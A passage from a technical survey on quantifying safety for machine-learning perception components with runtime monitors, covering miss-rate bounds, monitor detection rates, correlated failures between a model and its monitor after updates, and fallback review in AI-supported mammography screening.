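The second term has no failure rate because Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector always fails outside its conditions. Infinitely many inputs are possible outside those conditions, and nobody can test a representative sample of them.

Testers measure d on the detector's misses, so multiplying f by 1 − d does not require the detector and the monitor to fail independently. For the same reason, d applies only to the model version they tested. The formula also counts every flagged output as harmless, which is true only if the fallback works.

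The makers don't know the four values exactly, so they use upper bounds for f and o and lower bounds for d and g. (A higher o makes the result worse as long as 1 − g is larger than f(1 − d), which is nearly always the case.)

### The stop-sign example, step by step

To find the largest f that the target of 0.002 allows, rearrange the formula:

f = [0.002 − o(1 − g)] / [(1 − o)(1 − d)]

If the car never leaves its operating conditions and has no monitor, f can be 0.002. At a confidence level of 0.9999, the detector must then miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 test signs.

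Kläs and colleagues next account for use outside the conditions. They suppose that o is estimated at 0.0005 from fleet data on vehicle locations and the past rate of sign redesigns. This is a quarter of the target, so f falls to 0.0015. They treat o as a function that rises over time because signs, buildings and vehicles change. A detector that passes today may therefore fail the same calculation in a few years.

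The monitor then offsets part of this. At a miss rate of about 0.002, a test of 100,000 signs produces roughly 200 misses. If the monitor catches 85 of them, its observed detection rate is 42.5%, but the lower bound at 0.9999 confidence is only about 0.30. With d = 0.30, f can rise to 0.0021.

Adding a GPS check lets f rise to 0.0025. The example assumes that half of all out-of-conditions use happens outside Germany and that GPS detects 99% of that half, so g is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495.

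Finally, some test labels are wrong. Kläs and colleagues assume a labelling-error rate of 0.001 and count every such error as a hidden miss, so the observed rate must be 0.001 lower than the claimed rate. This brings the permitted observed rate back down to 0.0015.

| Evidence included so far | Permitted upper bound on the miss rate | Misses allowed in 100,000 test signs |
|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.0020 | 148 |
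| Use outside the conditions, o = 0.0005 | 0.0015 | About 105 |
| Monitor, d = 0.30 | 0.0021 | About 160 |
| GPS check, g = 0.495 | 0.0025 | About 190 |
| Labelling errors, 0.001 | 0.0015 | About 105 |

The detector in the example would not pass, because 200 misses in 100,000 signs give an upper bound on f of about 0.0026, above every limit in the table. The 200 misses illustrate how to calculate d, but a real safety argument would have to use the same test results in every step.

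### Two corrections to the calculation

In their published equation, Kläs and colleagues subtract f × d for the misses that the monitor catches, but the exact term is f(1 − o)d, because only misses within the operating conditions should count. Their equation therefore overstates the monitor's contribution by f × o × d, which is about 0.0000003 in the example. The permitted f is 0.0021 either way.

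The difference can matter in other systems. With f = 0.01, o = 0.05, d = 0.90 and g = 0.99, the exact formula gives a probability of 0.00145, while the published one gives 0.0010, which is nearly a third too low. The relative error is largest when the car often leaves its conditions and both kinds of detection work well. The exact formula is no harder to use, so there is no reason to use the approximation.

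The confidence level also needs correcting. The bounds on f and d each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 2 in 10,000. The two together therefore hold with a confidence level of only 0.9998. Testers can restore 0.9999 by calculating each bound at 0.99995. This lowers the bound on d by only about half a percentage point, and the test allows two or three fewer misses.

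Such confidence is much harder to justify for o and g, which depend partly on expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues ask for estimates that are pessimistic enough for the stated confidence level. At 0.9999, an expert's limits would have to be wrong only once in 10,000 such judgements, and nobody has a record long enough to check this. If we can justify only 99% confidence in the limit on o, the guaranteed confidence in the whole result is slightly below 99%, however many images the testers collect. A safety argument should therefore separate the statistical bounds from the expert estimates and show how the result changes when the estimates change.

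Testers can avoid one of the bounds by counting silent misses directly. The example has 200 − 85 = 115 of them, which gives an upper bound of about 0.0016. Adding the out-of-conditions term brings the total to 0.0019. The detector that failed the stepwise calculation therefore meets the target, although this total doesn't yet allow for wrong labels. The stepwise calculation is more pessimistic because it assumes that f and d are both at their unfavorable bounds.

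### Misses hidden by wrong labels

The allowance for labelling errors is the largest single adjustment in the example. The test contains only images that people have labelled as stop signs, so if a labeller overlooks a sign half hidden by a branch, that image never enters the test. Signs that are hard for people to spot are often hard for the detector too, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector misses every sign the labellers overlooked.

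The 0.001 must be a share of stop signs, which may be very different from the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset. In a collection of 100,000 road images with 200 stop signs, 100 wrong labels would give an overall error rate of 0.001. If all 100 were overlooked stop signs, the test would leave out half of the stop signs.

The calculation is also too generous because it multiplies all misses by 1 − d, including the hidden ones, and so assumes that the monitor catches 30% of misses that no tester has seen. If it catches none of these, the permitted rate in the last row of the table is about 0.0011 instead of 0.0015, and the test allows only about 70 misses.

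Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating the error rate from disagreements between labellers or from repeated labelling. This fails if the labellers share a mistaken convention, because they will agree on the wrong answer. Automatic checks have a similar weakness. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset of 400,000 labelled documents, found frequent and systematic errors caused by poorly defined categories. Common error-finding tools flag labels that differ from the predictions of a model trained on the same labels, but the model had learned the same errors and predicted them with high confidence. The audit concluded that only human review could establish the error rate.

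Such a review can be large. To support a rate of 0.001 at a confidence level of 0.9999, reviewers would need to search fresh footage containing about 9,200 stop signs and find none that the original labellers missed.

Test data can mislead even when its labels are correct. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (2023) lists three requirements for test data: the developers must not have used it before, it must represent the intended use, and its labels must be correct. The paper recommends estimating the remaining faults and including them in the test result, but the formula does this only for labels. Kläs and colleagues leave biased and incomplete samples to future work, although a sample with too few night images could easily change f by more than 0.001.

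### How few misses limit the credit for a monitor

Testers can learn about d only from misses, and a good detector makes few. The table shows the lower bound on d at 0.9999 confidence.

| Misses observed | Bound if the monitor catches 42.5% | Bound if the monitor catches all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 0.38 | 0.995 |

At a miss rate of 0.002, testers need a million labelled stop signs to see 2,000 misses. Catching all 10 misses in a test supports a d of only 0.40. To claim that a monitor catches 99% of misses, testers need at least 917 misses, and the monitor must catch them all.

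Improving the detector makes this worse, because fewer misses provide less evidence about the monitor. A detector with 105 misses, the number allowed in the last row of the earlier table, provides about half as much evidence as one with 200. If the monitor catches 45 of the 105, the bound on d is about 0.26, which lowers the permitted number of misses.

If testers produce extra misses with fog, blur or badly damaged signs, they get a more precise estimate, but for a mix of misses that may not match the one in use. A monitor that uses a blur score will catch many misses on blurred images but may catch none caused by an unusual background. The extra misses can help if testers measure d separately for each cause and know how common each cause is in use.

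### Why the GPS check gets credit and a novelty detector does not

Kläs and colleagues quantify the GPS check but treat learned novelty detectors only as a last defence against anything the makers overlooked. Novelty detection is a *one-class* problem because the makers have no representative sample from outside the operating conditions. For the GPS check, those outside conditions are simply locations across a border, so engineers can test the receiver on both sides.

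Experiments on runway detection show how much the choice of examples matters. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) approved their system only for clear daylight, then tested a novelty check on degraded images. The check measured brightness, saturation and two other image properties. The shares below include all the outputs it rejected, both correct and incorrect.

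| Images | Share flagged as unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 19% |
| Medium frosted blur | 19% |
| Light fog | 40% |
| Dense fog | 95% |
| Light random noise | Nearly 100% |

A maker could use this table to defend almost any value of g by choosing the right kind of degradation. For medium frosted blur, the check flagged no more images than usual, even though the runway detector's error rate nearly doubled.

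A more powerful detector may not solve the problem, because Li and colleagues found that the best features for spotting unfamiliar images depend on which images turn up. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of a distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average. In one test, though, the features that worked best for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on two others. To choose the right features, the makers would need to know in advance what kinds of unfamiliar images the system would receive.

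Even a perfect model of the familiar data would not guarantee that unfamiliar inputs are detected. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that probability density changes when the same data are expressed in different coordinates. For instance, if a sensor's readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, readings of 0.01 and 0.9 have the same density. If the software stores the square of each reading instead, the density for the 0.01 reading becomes 90 times that for the 0.9 reading. A rule that flags low-density inputs therefore depends on a choice of coordinates that the data do not determine.

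Calibrating the alarm threshold is a more promising reply. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) describes a warning system that guarantees a miss rate within a chosen limit, whatever score it uses. With a limit of 5%, the system missed 5% of unsafe cases and raised false alarms in 11% of safe ones. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) sets its alert threshold in a similar way. However, both need recorded unsafe cases that resemble future ones. The method therefore suits d, where testers can collect misses, but it doesn't supply the missing sample for g.

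*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a robot monitor only on successful runs, so its guarantee limits false alarms on new successful runs but not the share of failures the monitor misses. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) allows the data to change after calibration, but its bound on missed alarms loosens as new data differ more from the calibration data, and the bound is useless if the two don't overlap at all.

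The best reply is to claim credit only for named departures. The GPS check's value of 0.495 already covers only one, and the makers could credit a learned detector in the same way. Suppose fog accounts for 20% of out-of-conditions use, and tests on real fog, in the mix of densities that cars meet, support a detection rate of at least 90%. The fog detector then contributes 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 to g. If some foggy journeys are in France, the fog detector overlaps with the GPS check, and the makers should count those journeys only once.

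This is consistent with the theoretical work of Fang and colleagues, who conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work in every setting, but that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones differ clearly in content and style. Kläs and colleagues are therefore right to reject a number for "anything unusual", but their argument doesn't rule out a number for a learned detector of one well-defined change. A novelty detector can also contribute to d, since testers can count how many ordinary misses it flags.

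Kläs and colleagues are also less strict with o than with novelty detectors. The 50% figure for the share of out-of-conditions use that happens abroad is right only if the experts have correctly estimated all other out-of-conditions use, including changes that nobody has thought of. Fleet data can't provide that estimate. It would be clearer to list the known departures from the intended conditions with their measured frequencies, then add an explicit allowance for unknown ones, assuming none of them are detected.

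In the stop-sign example, the disagreement has little effect on the result, because even perfect detection of everything outside the conditions would raise the permitted f only from 0.0025 to 0.0029. Leaving the novelty detector out of the calculation can make the claim too pessimistic but never unsafe. The detector's benefit can still appear in the safety argument as qualitative evidence. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) notes that industrial safety cases already combine numbers for some components with qualitative reasoning for the rest.

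### Which number matters most

At the limit reached with the GPS check, the detector's misses within the operating conditions contribute 0.00175 of the total 0.002, and use outside those conditions contributes the other 0.00025. The makers therefore gain most from reducing f or increasing d.

This changes quickly if the car leaves the tested conditions more often. Without the GPS check, an o of 0.002 uses up the whole target, so even a detector that never misses a sign in Germany would fail. With the check, the limit is an o of about 0.004, or one encounter in 250. Beyond that point, more test images don't help, and the makers have to restrict where the car can operate, improve the check or extend the tested conditions.

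Extending the conditions may be easier than the worst-case assumption suggests. In the runway study, Dario and colleagues checked whether the aircraft was within its approved range of positions and angles. Based on the reported results, the detector failed on 22% of images outside that range and 20% of images inside it. The images outside the range still showed runways in good visibility, so they provide little evidence about more drastic departures. But where testers can sample a departure, they can replace the assumed 100% failure rate with a measured one.

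The value of f is an average weighted by the operational profile. Herd and colleagues keep a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night, to show where evidence is lacking. The estimates can come from *shadow mode*, in which the component runs in a real vehicle without controlling it. Each estimate includes an uncertainty of W/(n + W), where n is the number of observations and W is usually 2 for a component that either succeeds or fails. With W = 2, the uncertainty is 1 with no observations and 0.01 after 198. It helps identify where data are missing but can't replace an upper bound, since 198 successes are far too few to support a failure rate of 0.002.

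### What false alarms cost

The formula does not penalize false alarms. A monitor that flags every output has d = 1 and g = 1, so the probability of a silent miss is zero. Bensalem and colleagues describe this extreme case as safe but with bad performance.

The stop-sign test can't reveal the problem because it contains only images with signs, and most false alarms occur on the far more common images without one. Suppose a million road images include 2,000 stop signs, the detector misses 5 of them, and the monitor catches 30% of misses. If the monitor also flags 1% of the images without a sign, it raises almost 10,000 false alarms and catches one or two misses. Testers therefore need a second sample, with ordinary road images in realistic proportions, to measure how the monitor affects availability.

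*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes reporting three numbers: the hazard a monitor removes, the hazard that remains, and the loss of useful operation. Dario and colleagues applied these measures to 2,212 runway images. Their small detector was wrong on 20% of the images by a strict standard for locating the runway.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Images rejected although the output was right |
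|---|---|---|---|
| Position check | 21% | 23% | 16% |
| Novelty check | 19% | 20% | 15% |
| Check of the model's internal features | 11% | 20% | 7% |
| All three | 41% | 48% | 31% |

If a monitor rejected images at random, the share of errors it caught would equal the share of images it rejected. The position and novelty checks were hardly better than this at finding errors in this test, while the internal-feature check was nearly twice as good. The position check can still help keep the aircraft within its tested conditions, but its makers should count that benefit in g, not d.

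Together, the three monitors caught 48% of errors. Their separate detection rates add up to 63%, but they sometimes caught the same errors. Dario and colleagues consider the monitors complementary but conclude that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use.

Many studies don't report how often their methods raise false alarms. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews methods that guarantee how many objects a detector finds, and identifies only one study that gives the number of false detections at the guaranteed level. Without that number, a guarantee may be useless in practice. The 2021 warning system, like prediction sets, kept its guarantee even with random scores, but it then raised false alarms in 90–95% of safe cases.

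The performance lost to an alarm also depends on how the system responds. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) simulated two vehicles driving close together on a motorway. The following vehicle needs to know how much grip the leader has, because a leader on a dry road can stop sharply. When the follower always assumed the maximum possible grip, it needed an average gap of 14.7 metres. When it used a learned estimate and switched to the maximum only if the estimate was too uncertain, the gap fell to 12.6 metres. Adjusting the safety margin to the uncertainty of each estimate reduced the gap to 10.6 metres.

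These figures depend on assumed weather and error distributions, but they show that an alarm doesn't have to stop the vehicle. They also show a drawback of adding more learned components. If several uncertain estimates share one limit on total risk, each gets a stricter threshold, so the system falls back to worst-case values more often.

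## Testing the model and its monitor as a pair

Testers measure a monitor's detection rate on the failures of one model. When developers retrain the model, it fails on different inputs, and the monitor may catch a smaller share of the new failures. The whole system can therefore become less safe even if the update makes the model itself safer.

### How a safer model can cause more accidents

In this invented example, every hazard that the monitor misses causes an accident.

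| Per million trips | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards the model creates | 1,000 | 200 |
| Hazards the monitor detects | 990 (99%) | 180 (90%) |
| Accidents | 10 | 20 |

The update cuts hazards from 1 in 1,000 trips to 1 in 5,000, but accidents rise from 1 to 2 per 100,000 trips. An engineer who assumed the monitor still detected 99% of hazards would expect only 2 accidents per million trips, a tenth of the true number.

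The monitor has not changed. Suppose it reliably detects stopped cars ahead but often misses cyclists approaching from the side. The update taught the model to brake for stopped cars, which removed hundreds of hazards that the monitor would have caught anyway. The update also introduced ten new failures involving cyclists, all of which the monitor misses.

The harm comes from the new failures, not from the lower detection rate itself. If the update had removed 800 of the detected hazards and changed nothing else, the monitor would catch 190 of the remaining 200, or 95%, and there would still be 10 accidents.

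Popov and Strigini (2010) show in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* that an update to the model is guaranteed not to make the system worse only if it fixes some failures and causes none on inputs the model used to handle correctly. Strictly, the remaining failures must also stay the same, because a monitor may catch one wrong output and miss another on the same input. Developers can rarely guarantee this for a neural network, because retraining can change its behaviour on any input. Popov and Strigini conclude that a monitor's detection rate can be defined only for a specified component.

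### A simulated car at five stages of training

Terrosi and colleagues found the same effect with their simulated car, driven by a single neural network. The monitor was conventional software with its own lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The software tracked objects ahead, estimated how fast the car was approaching them, and triggered emergency braking when a crash was imminent. The researchers saved the network at five points in its training, C1 to C5, and used the same monitor with all five versions.

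Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed each recorded run with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the same hazard.

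The table shows the results for two levels of traffic, with the share of crashes prevented in place of a detection rate.

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **15 other vehicles** | | | | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Share of crashes prevented | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |
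| **30 other vehicles** | | | | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes prevented | 71% | 75% | 71% | 73% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.204 |

With 30 other vehicles, C5 on its own crashed 26% less often than C2, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. Averaged over all four levels of traffic, the crash rate with the monitor rose 13%, from 0.154 per km for C2 to 0.174 for C5. Someone who combined C5's own crash rate with the monitor's performance on C2 would have predicted a 31% fall, to 0.107.

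Terrosi and colleagues explain that the network learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to prevent crashes, and the remaining hazards were harder for the monitor. Training still helped overall. In the lighter traffic, C5 crashed 45% less often than C1 when both had the monitor.

The simulated car drove so badly that the researchers had plenty of crashes to count, but a mature product may change less from one version to the next. All five versions came from one training run. Each figure in the table is based on at most 600 crashes, so the small rise from 0.120 to 0.125 could be chance. The fall in the share of crashes prevented is more convincing, because it was 14 to 19 percentage points between C2 and C5 at all four levels of traffic.

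The monitor could only improve results in this simulation, because the replay method ignored its false alarms. These occurred in 0.4–1% of time steps, or about once every 10 to 25 seconds. In a real car, needless emergency braking could cause a rear-end collision. The study also counted scraping a fence the same as hitting a pedestrian.

Terrosi and colleagues offer their results as proof that the effect can happen, but they don't estimate how common it is. Because it can happen, a safety argument can't assume that an old detection rate still holds after an update.

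### Why separate tests save less than they seem to

Testing the model and the monitor separately seems to take far less data than testing them together. Suppose the target is at most 1 accident in 100,000 trips. By the zero-failure rule, testing the pair takes 300,000 trips without an accident for 95% confidence. Testing them separately seems to take only 3,000 trips without a hazard, to show that the hazard rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and 300 hazards, all caught by the monitor, to show that it detects at least 99% of them.

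But those 300 hazards must be ones the current model creates in normal use. A model that creates one hazard per 1,000 trips needs about 300,000 trips to create 300, so the saving disappears. Testers can save effort only by staging hazards or reusing ones from an earlier version of the model, and the monitor may be better at catching those than the hazards the current model creates.

Staged failures are sometimes an adequate substitute for real ones. Popov and Strigini give the example of hardware faults caused by cosmic rays. Engineers can expose a computer to more intense radiation of the same kind, which produces more faults without changing their mix. This argument doesn't work for design faults, because the bugs testers insert may be quite unlike the real ones. The same problem applies to a neural network's errors.

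Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to retest the whole system after every change to the learned component. A first check that takes less work is to run the old and new versions through the same recorded trips and look for failures that only the new pair lets through. This can stop a bad update early, but it can't bound the accident rate.

### Same sensors, same data, same blind spots

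Even for a fixed model, the average detection rate can mislead if the model and the monitor struggle in the same conditions. Let b(x) be the probability that the model fails on input x, and m(x) the probability that the monitor misses that failure. Averaged over the inputs in use, the probability of an undetected failure is

E[b] × E[m] + Cov(b, m)

The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for the model also tend to be hard for the monitor. Here is an invented example.

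| | Share of trips | Model fails | Monitor misses the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Night | 20% | 6 in 1,000 | 50% |

The model's average failure rate is 0.002 and the monitor's average miss rate is 18%, so multiplying them gives an undetected failure rate of 0.00036. But the monitor actually misses 34% of the failures, because 60% of them happen at night, when it misses more of them. The true rate of undetected failures is therefore 0.00068, almost twice the estimate.

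*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a way to measure this dependence between an AI model that builds software and one that checks it. Testers divide the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws planted independently. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. In the day and night example, the monitor misses 34% of the model's own failures and would miss 18% of failures staged evenly across all trips, so the ratio is about 1.9.

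A model and its monitor can fail together if they share components. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket lost both of its navigation units to the same numeric overflow because the backup ran the same software as the primary. Similarly, if a monitor uses the model's camera, glare that hides a sign from one may hide it from the other. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that compare a network's output with lidar measurements or with images from a second camera. A second camera can reveal a fault in the first, but fog may impair both.

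A monitor's training can also depend on the model. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, added haze and blur to road-sign images and measured one classifier's accuracy at each level. They trained a second network to predict from an image whether the classifier's accuracy in such conditions would be above 70%, between 40% and 70%, or lower. The car would drive normally, slow down or stop, respectively. If developers retrain the classifier, the same haze may reduce its accuracy by a different amount, and the monitor's training labels would then be out of date. Vardal and colleagues' process therefore includes rebuilding the monitors when the classifier changes.

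Other monitors check the model's output for inconsistencies. The one in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) caught 29 of 31 silent failures in difficult driving scenarios. In one case, it flagged that a nearby pedestrian had vanished from the network's output. This check can't reveal a pedestrian the network never detected. The sample is also small, so we can be 95% confident only that the detection rate is at least about 81%.

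### What diversity can buy

Engineers can make shared failures less likely by building the model and the monitor differently. The best evidence on how much this helps comes from *N-version programming*, in which several programs written separately to the same specification vote on each answer. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers worked separately, but their programs still failed together far more often than they would have if the failures had been independent.

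Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs written in three programming languages by different AI agents and models. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

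Diversity still helped a great deal. A single program failed 387 tests on average, while a group of three that decided by majority vote failed 131. About two-thirds of the groups had no failures. But if the failures had been independent, the groups would have averaged fewer than one failure each, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 100.

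Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern in programs from 12 language models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

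Buying the model and the monitor from different companies is not enough to make them independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models made more similar errors, so choosing the strongest model for each role may make the two more likely to fail together.

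*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such findings depend on how much agreement is expected by chance. Two models that both fail on hard questions will agree more often than a simple calculation predicts, even if neither influenced the other. This objection matters for explaining why the models agree, but it doesn't help the safety argument. If fog is hard for all models, the detector and its monitor will still fail together in fog.

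A conventional check such as the lidar monitor avoids many of a neural network's weaknesses, but it can't correct a mistake in the specification. If the engineers left temporary stop signs at roadworks out of the specification, both components may ignore them. An update can also change how effective the monitor is. Terrosi and colleagues' monitor shared no sensor or training data with the network, and it still prevented a smaller share of C5's crashes. Diversity is a good reason to expect fewer joint failures, but engineers have to test the pair together to find out how many remain.

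### Three measures of a monitor's benefit

To calculate the three measures that Guerin and colleagues propose, give each trip a safety score S and a mission score M, and average over n trips:

- safety gain = (1/n) Σ [S(model with monitor) − S(model alone)]
- residual hazard = (1/n) Σ [S(perfect model) − S(model with monitor)]
- availability cost = (1/n) Σ [M(model alone) − M(model with monitor)]

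The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the model alone. In the first example, let S be 0 for a trip with an accident and 1 otherwise. Let M be 0 for a trip that the monitor stops needlessly and 1 otherwise, and suppose the monitor needlessly stops 5,000 of every million trips.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 0.00099 | 0.00018 |
| Residual hazard | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
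| Availability cost | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The residual hazard, which is the figure to compare with the accident target, has doubled. The safety gain has fallen by more than 80%, mostly because the model now makes fewer errors for the monitor to catch. The availability cost is the same, so the monitor now triggers about 28 needless stops for each accident it prevents, up from 5.

The result depends heavily on what is measured. Guerin and colleagues simulated a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars, in 53 runs with faults such as smoke or sun flare added to the camera images. The monitor caught about three-quarters of the detector's errors when they scored each image separately, with an availability cost of only 0.065. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and the availability cost was 0.80 when they scored accidents and driving time instead. Any alarm stopped the car for the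 rest of the run, so one false alarm could take away many seconds of driving.

The safety gain can be negative. In a test of emergency drone landings, the monitor sometimes rejected a safe landing area when the alternative was worse. Guerin and colleagues stress that all three measures apply only to the model and operating conditions tested.

### What an assessor can learn from a monitor's log

Once a system is in service, the monitor's log provides further evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows the model's proposed action or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a hazard or raising a false alarm. Reviewers can usually judge an allowed action by what happened next. After an intervention, they have to reconstruct what would have happened without it,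 because a safe stop doesn't show that stopping was necessary.

Let P be the probability of a false alarm per decision and Q the probability of a missed hazard. The assessor wants 95% confidence that P + Q is below a bound b. To get it, the assessor uses conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs. In Salako and Muhammad's example, the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that P + Q is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and believes neither P nor Q can be below 10⁻¹⁵.

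If the monitor makes no mistakes, the probability of n correct decisions is (1 − P − Q)ⁿ. This depends only on the sum P + Q, so the split between the two types of failure doesn't affect it.

Now suppose the monitor makes 900 billion correct decisions, enough to support a bound of about 1.098 × 10⁻¹⁰, and then misses a hazard. The worst-case prior contains two possible monitors, a good one that only just meets the engineering target and a bad one that only just exceeds b. The table shows how likely each is to produce the recorded failure on any one decision.

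| What the assessor takes into account | Good monitor | Bad monitor | Ratio, bad to good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure of unknown type | 1.090 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.098 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.008 |
| A missed hazard, with P and Q each at least 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.098 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 110,000 |
| A missed hazard, with no minimum for P or Q separately | 0 | 1.098 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Unlimited |

If the assessor ignores the type of failure, both monitors are about equally likely to produce it, so the failure is hardly evidence against the good one. If the assessor knows that the monitor missed a hazard, the worst case is a good monitor whose errors are nearly all false alarms. Such a monitor would almost never miss a hazard, so the miss is strong evidence that the monitor is the bad one.

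Further correct decisions restore confidence very slowly because the two monitors' total failure rates are so similar. The number needed is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio. It is about 9 billion if the assessor ignores the type and roughly 10 trillion if the assessor uses it. If 10,000 cars each make ten decisions a second around the clock, they would take about a day to reach the first number and three years to reach the second. Without separate minimums for P and Q, the good monitor might be incapable of missing a hazard, so a single miss would rule it out and no further evidence could restore the assessor's confidence.

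The method is conservative only with respect to the evidence and statistical model the assessor gives it, so leaving out the type of failure may not be safe. If the log doesn't record the types, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the least favourable result. The assessor also needs evidence to justify the minimums, such as the error rates of similar systems. The exact values of the minimums matter less. Raising both from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² would still leave about 40% of the 10 trillion decisions to make.

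These calculations assume that the reviewers label every decision correctly and that the decisions are independent, but decisions a tenth of a second apart clearly are not. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt about independence, confidence first rose with the number of correct decisions but eventually fell, because a very long run without failures may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

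The results also apply only until the next significant software update. A model update counts, because Q is the probability that the model proposes a hazardous action and the monitor allows it. After retraining, the old log comes from a different pair, even if the monitor is unchanged.

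## Testing what happens after an output is flagged

The stop-sign calculation assumes that the fallback always works. If the monitor flags a share d of all misses and the fallback handles a share h of those flagged, together they prevent harm from d × h of all misses. When d is 0.9, lowering h from 1 to 0.8 raises the share of misses that can still do harm from 10% to 28%.

A fallback needs enough time to act, information the model lacked, and the capacity to handle every case it receives. Medical screening provides the best evidence on all three, because trials can follow patients after the flag.

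### Errors left after review

In this invented example, a clinic's model reads 10,000 scans a month and gets 300 wrong. When the model abstains, the case is flagged and a reviewer decides it. Reviewers get 5% of flagged cases wrong and have time for 1,000 a month. If more arrive, reviewers hurry, and their error rate rises in proportion to the overload.

| Abstention rate | Errors among the model's answers | Errors left, with enough reviewers | Errors left, with time for only 1,000 cases |
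|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 10% | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| 20% | 50 | 150 | 250 |
| 30% | 20 | 170 | 470 |

At an abstention rate of 10%, the model's accepted errors fall by 200, but the reviewers add 50 of their own, some of them on scans that the model had read correctly. Flagging a second thousand scans doesn't reduce total errors even with enough reviewers, because the model and the reviewers both get 5% of those scans wrong. With too few reviewers, a 30% abstention rate leaves more errors than no abstention. An engineer who looked only at the model's accepted errors would see them fall steadily from 300 to 20.

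Reviewers who don't rush will build up a backlog instead. At a 20% abstention rate, the backlog grows by 1,000 cases a month, so after three months a new case waits about three months for a decision.

Testers should measure the reviewers' error rate on flagged cases, which are often harder than average for people too. They should also plan for surges in flagged cases. In the earlier example of a new camera lens, abstentions rose from 20% to 25%, which gives reviewers a quarter more work just as the model becomes less reliable.

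### The Swedish mammography trial

European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, which takes a lot of specialist time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, in programmes that are short of radiologists.

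The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) in Sweden tested whether a runtime signal could be used to decide which mammograms need a second reader. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the 7.2% of examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists looked at after first reading the images without the marks.

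Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (2026). The counts of readings and detected cancers come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
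|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

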